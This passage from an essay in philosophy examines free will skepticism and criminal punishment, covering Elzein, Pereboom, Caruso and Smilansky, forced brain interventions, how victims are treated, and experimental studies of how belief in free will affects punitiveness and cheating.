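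This is a good answer to Lewis but not a full answer to Strawson or Morris. A patient may have a lawyer and a right of appeal and still spend his days among people who never argue with him or expect anything of him.

Morris's comparison also leaves out a state that publishes its rules, attaches modest penalties to them and lets people choose whether to obey, all for the sake of deterrence. *Deterrent Punishment and Respect for Persons* argues that deterrent punishment can respect offenders as autonomous people if the state never punishes the innocent or punishes the guilty excessively. A state that threatens Cole with a penalty at least treats him as someone who can think about what will happen to him. If that is the respect Morris wanted, a state can show it without believing that anyone deserves to suffer.

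### Three senses of responsibility

Elzein thinks these critics confuse different senses of "responsible". The first, which she calls accountability, amounts to basic desert and is the only one skeptics deny. The second, attributability, concerns whether an act reflects the person's own intentions and values. Cole's stabbings are attributable to him, whereas accidentally knocking over someone's drink would not be. The third, taken responsibility, means sincerely committing oneself to something, such as looking after a child, controlling one's temper or making amends.

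People can take responsibility without being accountable. A parent may ask a small child to take responsibility for feeding the hamster without thinking that the child will deserve to suffer if she forgets. A driver who hits a pedestrian through bad luck may decide to help the pedestrian's family, though he wasn't to blame and the accident didn't reflect his values. The child and the driver need some ability to care about others, respond to reasons and stick to a decision, but they don't need the kind of free will that skeptics doubt.

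Elzein uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to examine what makes treatment dehumanising. Alex, a violent young criminal, first goes to a grim prison where the guards despise him and the chaplain tries to reason with him. He then moves to a clean, modern clinic. The doctors there make him watch violent films while a drug makes him feel he is suffocating, until he can't bear violence. Nobody blames him, and hardly anybody talks to him. He asks whether he is "just like some animal or dog".

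Strawson's readers might say that the clinic is worse because the doctors have stopped holding Alex responsible. Elzein replies that they have also taken away his power to decide to behave better, and she thinks it is this loss that dehumanises him. We can test this by changing the story. The conditioning would be no less degrading if the doctors hated Alex and told him every day that he deserved the drug. And if they never blamed him, but helped him notice when he was losing his temper and trusted him with a job, the complaint that he is treated like an animal would lose most of its force.

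She argues that Caruso's policies would strengthen people's ability to take responsibility. For example, poverty and lead poisoning make it harder to resist impulses, and education makes it easier to think ahead. She also points out that Norwegian prisons encourage prisoners to look after their surroundings and do work similar to jobs outside prison, while British and American prisons offer fewer opportunities to do so.

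Detention is harder to reconcile with Elzein's view than schools are. While detained, Cole can't show that he is able to leave a bar without a fight. She objects only to denying people this chance unnecessarily, so she can accept detaining a man who is very likely to attack someone. But her principle requires the state to do more than keep him comfortable. It should give him more freedom as he shows that he can handle it, perhaps starting with supervised evenings out, even though keeping him inside would be slightly safer.

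The principle gives skeptics another reason to leave Cole's hot-tempered neighbour alone. The legal philosopher Ken Levy (not Neil Levy, who argues from luck) predicts that a society without culpability would lock up people who have committed no crime, based on things like childhood neglect and drug use. Elzein answers that this would make people's own intentions about their future irrelevant. Ken Levy thinks a society worried about safety would override such reasons, and there is some historical support for his view. In the 1960s, three American doctors responded to urban riots by proposing that brain surgery might prevent violence on a large scale. Elzein replies that doctors in every field once ignored consent, and that states which believed in retribution burned people alive. This shows that belief in desert doesn't reliably prevent cruelty, but not that a state without the belief would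 be careful.

### Protest without desert

Taking responsibility is mostly about the future, but the man Cole stabbed may want to confront him about what he did. Caruso thinks skepticism undermines retributive punishment and also resentment and indignation, insofar as these attitudes rest on desert. Elzein suspects skeptics may not have to give up so much. If your husband makes a hurtful remark, you can resent it without thinking it would be good in itself for him to suffer. You probably want him to understand why it hurt. If Elzein is right, rejecting retribution doesn't commit anyone to Strawson's objective attitude.

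Pereboom more cautiously redefines blame as moral protest. To blame Cole is to protest against him for acting immorally. Besides repairing relationships and preserving victims' integrity, the protest may protect other people or help him become a better person.

Pereboom's view allows people to blame Cole on most of the occasions when a retributivist would, because a victim can have reason to protest even if Cole will never change. One could therefore suspect that it is desert under another name, but the two views differ when protest can't achieve anything. The all-knowing judge who meets Cole after death has nobody to protect and no relationship to repair, so on Pereboom's view the judge has no reason to blame him. And if the protest hurts Cole, a retributivist may welcome his pain for its own sake, while Pereboom can accept it only as a bad side effect or as a means to something better.

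Protest seems to presuppose that Cole did something wrong. Skeptics who doubt that anyone acts wrongly would instead have to protest that the stabbing was bad and demand that Cole never do it again. That complaint is slightly weaker, though it may be enough for most purposes.

Pereboom's account of forgiveness as giving up one's protest also suggests an answer to Lewis's remark about mercy. Lewis asked how anyone could pardon a man "for having a gumboil or a club foot", since pardon requires guilt. Nobody protests against a club foot, so there is no protest to give up, but Cole's victim could decide that he no longer needs to hold the stabbing against Cole.

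The philosopher Hanna Pickard, who has worked with people with personality disorders, defends a related practice that she calls responsibility without blame. Staff expect patients to answer for violent or self-destructive behaviour and to work on changing it, but try not to respond with anger or contempt. Elzein reports that Pickard thinks this approach improves behaviour in therapy and criminal justice.

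Strawson might call this a more sophisticated way of managing people, because the staff hold patients responsible in order to change them. That objection would have some force if the staff were only pretending. But they can sincerely believe that Cole is able to do better, and they can tell him exactly why they are asking him to try. Alex's drug works whatever he thinks of the doctors' reasons, whereas Pickard's approach works only if Cole thinks about what he did and decides to change. So these practices restore much of what Strawson and Morris wanted to protect. A retributivist will still feel that something is missing, because the practices don't restore any reason to make Cole suffer when it would do no good.

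### Compulsory brain interventions

Suppose an injection with few side effects could stop Cole from being dangerous, but he refuses it. Detaining him for twenty years would restrict him far more than a brief injection would. The principle of least infringement therefore seems to require the state to inject him by force. If Cole is only a source of danger, it is hard to see why this would be wrong.

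Some governments already use drugs in a similar way. Shaw (2022), in *Neuroscience, Criminal Sentencing, and Human Rights*, explains that drugs that lower testosterone or reduce its effects also affect sexual thoughts and motives. California authorises one for certain sexual offenders whose victims were under thirteen. Elsewhere offenders may take such drugs voluntarily, as a condition of parole or in exchange for early release. The evidence that they work isn't robust, though some studies suggest that they help certain offenders more than psychological therapy does. Researchers are also studying drugs that might reduce aggression and magnetic brain stimulation that might increase empathy.

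Shaw argues that a right to mental integrity protects people from deliberate interference with their minds by means that bypass their reason. Violating this right can be wrong even if it doesn't hurt, because it shows disrespect for the person's ability to reason. Skeptics can accept this right. They think Cole is dangerous but can understand reasons, and that ability matters even if he doesn't deserve blame. Believing in desert also doesn't rule out forced treatment. A retributivist could think that Cole deserves ten years in prison and that the state should drug him while he is there.

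Prison harms minds too. Shaw cites a study of 24 high-income countries in which the suicide rate among male prisoners was three times that of men in general, and the rate among female prisoners nine times that of women in general. Some philosophers reply that prison damages people's minds only as a side effect, whereas brain interventions aim to change them. Shaw doubts that this difference matters much when the harms are equally severe. Shaw wants the state to look for less harmful methods and, where possible, let prisoners choose, rather than impose whichever method works better.

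Pereboom and Caruso, who consider deep brain stimulation with surgically implanted electrodes as a last resort for psychopaths, also lean towards requiring consent. Borbón (2024), in *Free will, quarantines, and moral enhancements*, quotes their view that leaving the final choice to the subject is "an attractive option". Borbón, who also rejects free will, is firmer, and thinks that dragging someone to an operating room would be brutal and would violate the person's dignity. He has no objection to treatment with consent, and mentions a man whose brain tumour had led him to commit sexual offences. Doctors solved the problem by removing the tumour with the man's agreement.

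Skeptics have a good reason to be as firm as Borbón. How much a measure infringes on someone depends partly on what he cares about. One man might gladly take a drug that made him calmer, while another would rather spend years in detention than have the state alter his personality. If Cole is competent, he is usually the best judge of which is worse for him, so the principle of least infringement itself supports letting him choose. This fits the comparison with disease. New York's doctors offered to remove Mary Mallon's gallbladder, which they thought harboured the typhoid. She refused, and they didn't operate by force, although surgery might have spared her decades of isolation. Most people would think the doctors were right not to, whatever they think of isolating her.

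In *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, McCormick (2023) doubts that such choices are always genuine. Caruso suggests treating psychopathic offenders with neurofeedback, which trains people to alter their own brain activity. McCormick points out that they can hardly refuse if the only alternative is lifelong detention. This is a serious worry, but pressure doesn't always make an offer wrong. If the state may already detain Cole because he is dangerous, offering him treatment gives him another option, and withholding it wouldn't make him any freer. The offer becomes coercive if officials exaggerate the danger he poses or keep his building unpleasant to get him to agree.

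Elzein's view suggests that the kind of treatment also matters. A drug that gave Cole a few more seconds to think before he lost his temper would help him take responsibility for his behaviour. One that left him too sick to raise his arm would work like Alex's conditioning. Consent might still make the second drug permissible, but the state should be much more reluctant to offer it.

### What victims could complain about

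McCormick also thinks that protecting offenders' dignity may mean slighting their victims. She imagines a student, Aaliyah, who goes to a party. Someone drugs her drink, and Brock, one of the hosts, sexually assaults her. Aaliyah reports him and testifies, and a court finds him guilty. The judge might decide that the trial has frightened Brock so much that he is no longer dangerous, and let him go. Or the judge might send him for a year to a prison like the one on Norway's Bastøy island, with tennis, skiing and a beach. Brock then returns to the small college and philosophy classes he shares with Aaliyah. She has to see him every day, change her subject or leave.

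The name alludes to Brock Turner, who served three months of a six-month jail sentence in California for sexually assaulting Chanel Miller. He was sentenced in a legal system based on punishment, so skeptics aren't the only ones who can slight victims. But many people saw Turner's sentence as a failure of that system, whereas Caruso's principles could require a similar result.

Caruso had already replied to an earlier version of this complaint by asking what victims want. A 2016 survey by the Alliance for Safety and Justice, an American group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, polled more than 800 crime victims. By two to one, they wanted the system to focus more on rehabilitating offenders than on punishing them. By 15 to one, they preferred more spending on schools to more spending on prisons. Six in ten preferred shorter sentences and more spending on prevention and rehabilitation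 over keeping people in prison for as long as possible.

This is useful evidence against politicians who assume every victim wants long sentences, but we can infer less from it about Aaliyah. The survey covered crime victims in general, and someone who has had a bicycle stolen may feel very differently from someone who has survived a rape. The question about sentences left out people who want neither shorter sentences nor the longest possible ones. Someone can also prefer schools to prisons as a matter of policy and still want their own attacker to spend years in prison.

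Caruso also argues that victims have no right to see offenders suffer. Even retributivists wouldn't let the victim of an armed robbery demand the robber's execution, because the robber doesn't deserve to die. If nobody deserves to suffer, the state doesn't violate a victim's rights by refusing to make anyone suffer for her satisfaction. This follows if skeptics are right about desert, but Aaliyah could accept the argument and still object that she is the one who has to leave.

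The obvious remedy is to make Brock study somewhere else. Caruso could justify this as protection if Brock might assault Aaliyah again. It is harder to justify if Brock is no longer dangerous, because Caruso matches restrictions to danger. Aaliyah's distress can't be enough by itself, since she might be just as distressed by an innocent student who looked like Brock, and the college shouldn't expel that student. But Brock, unlike the innocent student, created a situation in which either he or Aaliyah has to give something up. Farrell's principle about who should bear an unavoidable harm would put the burden on Brock, without supposing that it is good for him to suffer. Caruso would have to add something like this principle to his model. McCormick suggests that Caruso may need further principles to protect victims, and this would be a modest one.

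Victims can also receive compensation without appeal to desert. *Justice without Moral Responsibility?* notes that people with mental disorders who negligently injure others may have to compensate their victims, however severe the disorder. So a court could order Cole to pay for his victim's medical care, although he may not have much money.

### Acknowledgement and restorative justice

Money may not give victims what they most want. A crime can make a victim feel that he doesn't count, and the philosopher Jean Hampton argued that punishment is a way for the community to deny this. Skeptics can accept part of that denial. A court can still find publicly that Cole stabbed an innocent man and that this was a terrible thing to do. The state can show that it means this by paying for the victim's treatment, protecting him and admitting any failures of its own.

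Some victims will feel that condemnation is only words unless the offender loses something too. This is understandable in a society that marks the seriousness of crimes by the length of sentences. But if the state adds two years to Cole's detention to reassure his victim, it uses him for someone else's benefit, just as it would if it added them for deterrence. Pereboom might allow a small penalty for this purpose, for the same reasons he allows modest deterrent ones. Caruso couldn't, so he would have to hope that people could learn to express condemnation differently, which might take a long time.

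Restorative justice offers victims something more personal, and there is good evidence that many value it. In *Restorative Justice Conferencing* (2013), Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of meetings between victims and offenders, which included interviews with 734 victims. Those assigned to a meeting were consistently more satisfied with how the authorities had handled their cases than those who went through the ordinary process alone. Caroline Angel and colleagues (2014) studied 192 victims of robbery and burglary in London, and found that serious symptoms of post-traumatic stress were about half as common among those assigned to a meeting as among the others.

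In these trials, though, both the victim and the offender had agreed to meet before the researchers assigned them to groups. We can't infer from the results what would help Aaliyah if she never wanted to see Brock again. In the London study, the meetings were added to ordinary prosecution and sentencing. Some other trials used meetings in place of prosecution, but mainly for young offenders. So a meeting can give victims something that punishment alone doesn't, but nobody has shown that it would satisfy victims of serious violence if the offender then went home.

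A skeptical offender might also apologise badly. If Cole tells the man he stabbed that his temper was bad luck and that he couldn't have done otherwise, the man may feel worse than if Cole had said nothing. Cole could do better by following the example of Elzein's unlucky driver, who asks what the family needs and tries to provide it, rather than starting by explaining that the accident wasn't his fault. Cole could admit what he did, say that it was terrible and commit to making up for it as far as he can, whatever he believes about free will.

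## Doubting free will and its effects on punishment and conduct

Smilansky doubts that a society of free will skeptics would produce many apologies like this. He shares many of the skeptics' doubts but argues that trying to live without belief in free will and desert would be a dangerous and irresponsible gamble.

One danger is that people may excuse their wrongdoing before they commit it. Suppose we tell Cole that he must leave his knife at home, but also that nobody could ever justly blame him for using it. On his way to the bar, Cole would already know that he had an excuse. Smilansky calls this the "Present Danger of the Future Retrospective Excuse". He thinks the prospect of guilt and blame helps people resist temptation, and that children who grew up without it would be less likely to become reliable adults.

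Smilansky also points out that hardly any society we know of has done without the idea that people are responsible for what they can control. Even Calvinists, who believed God had decided in advance who would be saved, held one another to very strict codes of conduct. Many societies have also punished people for what their relatives did. Smilansky considers it one of humanity's greatest achievements to have insisted that people answer only for their own choices, and he fears that skeptics would undo it. He thinks we would lose real credit as well as fair punishment. Skeptics can be glad that a mother brought up her children through decades of poverty, but he thinks they can't give her real credit for it.

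Caruso's ban on restraining people who pose no threat would protect a murderer's harmless son as firmly as the principle of desert does. The lack of a precedent is a reason to move slowly, but a state that makes its prisons milder can make them harsher again if crime rises. It would be harder to restore a belief that people had come to see as false. So Smilansky's argument counts more against a campaign to persuade everyone that nobody deserves anything than against Caruso's policies. Smilansky would support some similar reforms, since he wants to end cruel punishments that do no good and change the conditions that lead to crime.

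Smilansky himself proposes that most people keep beliefs he considers partly illusory, which he admits is "somewhat demeaning". In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Smilansky (2025) explains that the beliefs aren't wholly false, because people have a limited kind of control that matters morally. Even so, a judge who accepted his view would have to tell Cole that he deserved ten years while privately thinking the sentence was, in a deeper sense, unjust, and it is hard to see how the state could be open about that.

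### Whether belief in desert does harm

Skeptics reply that the belief Smilansky wants to keep already does harm. The philosopher Bruce Waller argues that once people think suffering is deserved, it stops troubling them, so the belief gets in the way of reform. Caruso, in *Morality is motivated by getting revenge*, connects this belief with belief in a just world, the conviction that people generally get what they deserve. When something terrible happens to an innocent person, people often protect this conviction by deciding that she brought it on herself. Caruso gives the example of people blaming rape victims for what they wore or drank, and he thinks people blame the poor for their poverty in much the same way.

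These are serious harms, but belief in a just world is different from belief in desert. A retributivist thinks that Cole deserves to suffer whether or not he ever does, and that the man he stabbed didn't deserve to be stabbed. Someone who says that a rape victim got what she deserved is wrong about desert, and a retributivist can say so. Caruso can answer that the beliefs tend to go together, and he cites research in which people who believed more strongly in free will also believed more strongly in a just world. We can't tell from that correlation whether people who stopped believing in free will would also stop believing in a just world.

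Smilansky thinks that if neither side can show how a society of skeptics would turn out, we should avoid the risk. But the present system is certain to harm the people it imprisons, and Caruso's epistemic argument puts the burden of proof on those who harm others deliberately. If Cole probably doesn't deserve his sentence, the mere possibility that milder treatment would end badly seems too weak a reason to keep him suffering. Smilansky needs evidence that a bad outcome is fairly likely.

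### What people punish for

Giving up desert wouldn't change much if most people already punished only to prevent crime. Kevin Carlsmith, John Darley and Paul Robinson (2002) tested whether they do in *Why Do We Punish?*, three studies with about 1,000 people. They asked people to sentence imaginary offenders and varied the details. Sentences depended heavily on how serious the crime was and hardly at all on how often such crimes went undetected. Someone who wanted to deter crime should punish more severely when offenders are hard to catch. Many people sentenced this way even though they said they favoured deterrence.

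In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), the same researchers varied how likely the offender was to commit another crime. This made little difference to the sentences people chose, except when a brain tumour had caused the violence. People then cared more about stopping the man from hurting anyone than about giving him what he deserved. Pereboom wants us to respond to every offender in roughly this way. People can evidently do this, but they may need to believe that the offender's control over his actions is badly impaired.

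People will also punish when it can't do any good. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let participants pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had behaved unfairly in an experiment. Participants often paid even when that person would never find out about the punishment, and so couldn't learn from it. Smilansky can fairly say that such a strong motive will be hard to remove.

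### Whether doubt makes people punish less

More people could read arguments against free will without changing their minds. If they came to doubt free will, they might become less eager to punish, and they might also behave worse. But they could also go on punishing and behaving exactly as before, so whether the arguments persuade people is a separate question from whether doubt changes what they do.

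*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) reports the best-known experiments on punishment. In an initial online survey of 244 Americans, people who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution (standardised coefficient 0.24), but no more supportive of punishment for the sake of its good effects.

In the next study, 46 students read a passage by the scientist Francis Crick that either rejected free will or discussed something else. They then sentenced the reformed killer from the case that Caruso uses against retributivists. Those who read the passage rejecting free will recommended a further prison term of about five years on average, while the others recommended about ten. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large for a single page of reading.

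Another 88 students read popular science articles, none of which mentioned free will. Some read about brain research suggesting that actions do not always follow from conscious intentions, and the others read about nuclear power and headache remedies. Students who had read about the brain gave sentences that were 0.45 standard deviations shorter and thought the killer less blameworthy.

Finally, the researchers questioned 68 students at the beginning and end of a ten-week course. Those taking neuroscience became more lenient. Those taking geography also moved in that direction, though not significantly, and the difference between the classes was well within what chance would produce. This is weak evidence that learning about the brain makes people less punitive.

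Even the students who had just read Crick's case against free will wanted to keep the killer in prison for about five more years, although in the story this would prevent nothing. None of the students said they doubted the treatment would work, though some may have had doubts they didn't mention.

Later experiments were less encouraging for skeptics. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in which researchers tried to change people's beliefs about free will. The table compares people who received a message against free will with people who received a neutral message or one in favour of it. Differences are in standard deviations, and an interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect.

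| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Severity of punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 |
| Antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including cheating | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 |

The messages against free will weaken belief in it only slightly. With a difference of 0.29, a person who received such a message would believe in free will less than a person who didn't about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The results for punishment are consistent with either a modest fall in severity or a very small rise.

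Such weak messages are unlikely to have a large effect on punishment. If the survey of 244 Americans was right about how closely belief in free will is related to support for retribution, and the belief causes the support, then lowering the belief by 0.29 standard deviations should lower the support by only 0.24 times 0.29, or about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 6,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small. The effect of the Crick passage on sentences was more than ten times as large, but the experiment had only 46 students, so much of the effect may have been chance.

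Genschow and colleagues also mention an experiment in which reading a text against free will affected professional judges' belief in free will but not their judgments. Judges may be harder to influence than students because they are trained and must follow sentencing rules. If so, skeptics who want milder sentences will probably have to change the rules as well as people's minds.

### Whether doubt makes people behave worse

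People who share Smilansky's fears about conduct often cite two experiments by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008). *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) describes both. In the first, 30 people read one of two passages by Crick and then did sums on a computer for money. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answers appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read the passage against free will cheated more, by 0.88 standard deviations. The second experiment divided 122 people into five groups and gave some of them a chance to overpay themselves for a test. People who had read statements supporting determinism took more money than the others, by 0.84 standard deviations.

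Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to repeat these results in five studies of between 162 and 982 people each, and largely failed. Three of the studies, with more than 1,500 people in total, measured cheating. The researchers concluded that belief in free will is harder to change reliably than earlier work had implied, and that its link with immoral behaviour may not be consistent.

The table's interval for antisocial behaviour and attitudes excludes zero, which favours Smilansky, but selective publication may explain this. The large effects came mostly from small studies, while larger studies tended to find no effect. This pattern often appears when researchers publish small studies only if the results are striking. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for it, the estimated effect fell to zero. Such corrections are imprecise, so a small effect on conduct remains possible.

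A more recent experiment, reported in *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (2026), found a different pattern. People encouraged to believe in determinism were less willing to turn a trolley away from its victims and less willing to help in a scenario based on the work of the philosopher Peter Singer. They were no more willing to push someone off a footbridge. The choices were imaginary, and each difference was only just statistically significant. If the differences are real, they suggest that doubting free will makes people more passive rather than more violent. That would still be harmful, since a society needs people who will help strangers.

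It also isn't clear that doubts about free will would be the cause of any change in conduct. The messages in these experiments weaken belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, about as much as they weaken belief in free will. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will*, a study of helping, found that belief in dualism predicted helping better than belief in free will did. So if reading Crick makes someone less helpful, it may be because they now think they have no soul. Levy's argument from luck doesn't involve souls, and it might affect people differently, especially if they also heard why they should still take responsibility for what they do.

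### Brief experiments and lasting change

Reading a page of Crick doesn't make someone a free will skeptic. Genschow and colleagues found that the effect on belief in free will was larger right after the message than at the end of the same session. *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026) found no effect beyond the first session when participants were kept from connecting the later questions about free will with the text they had read. In some earlier experiments, people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

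Smilansky worries about people who grow up in a society where parents, teachers and courts all reject desert. A brief experiment can't test the effects of such an upbringing. The failure to find more cheating therefore doesn't prove that his gamble would be safe, though it does mean he can't use the cheating experiments as evidence that it would be dangerous.

Surveys can study beliefs that people have held for years, but they can't easily show causation. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, surveyed 8,917 people and found that those who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive about everyday wrongs.

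Solum, Stephenson and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, compared 98 Norwegians, 115 Swedes and 115 British people, mostly recruited through a website for research volunteers. Everyone read about a healthcare worker who murders an elderly man after an argument over a card game. People with a stronger belief in free will wanted a more severe punishment and attached less importance to treating offenders. But people with a stronger belief in determinism didn't attach significantly more importance to treatment, perhaps because some of them doubted that offenders could change. Skeptics therefore can't assume that teaching people about the causes of crime will make them keener on rehabilitation.

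British participants wanted harsher punishment than Norwegians did and believed more strongly in free will, by 2.2 points on a scale from 5 to 35. But across the whole sample, a 2.2-point difference in belief went with a difference of only about a tenth of a point, on a seven-point scale, in how severe a punishment people wanted. Belief in free will therefore probably explains little of the difference in punishment between the countries. Norwegians scored 21.3 on average, slightly above the middle of the free will scale, so a country can have mild prisons without its people giving up on free will. This fits Smilansky's view that we can make punishment more humane while still holding people responsible.

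The researchers also asked what should happen to the murderer after a treatment that was certain to work. Answers didn't differ significantly between the three countries. In the whole sample, each extra point of belief in free will was associated with about a quarter higher odds of choosing the maximum punishment over immediate release. This looks like a desire for retribution, unless people doubted that the treatment would work. Wanting to punish someone may also strengthen belief in free will. Solum and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that people believe in it more after they encounter wrongdoing.

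This evidence can't settle whether Cole deserves to suffer. Pereboom's argument about Plum would be just as strong whether everyone who stopped believing in free will became kinder and more honest or took up stealing. The evidence does matter to someone like Vargas, who justifies blame by its effects, but skeptics don't deny that kind of responsibility. A retributivist who learned that belief in desert caused more cruelty than it prevented could still think that Cole deserved ten years, while wishing that fewer people believed in desert.
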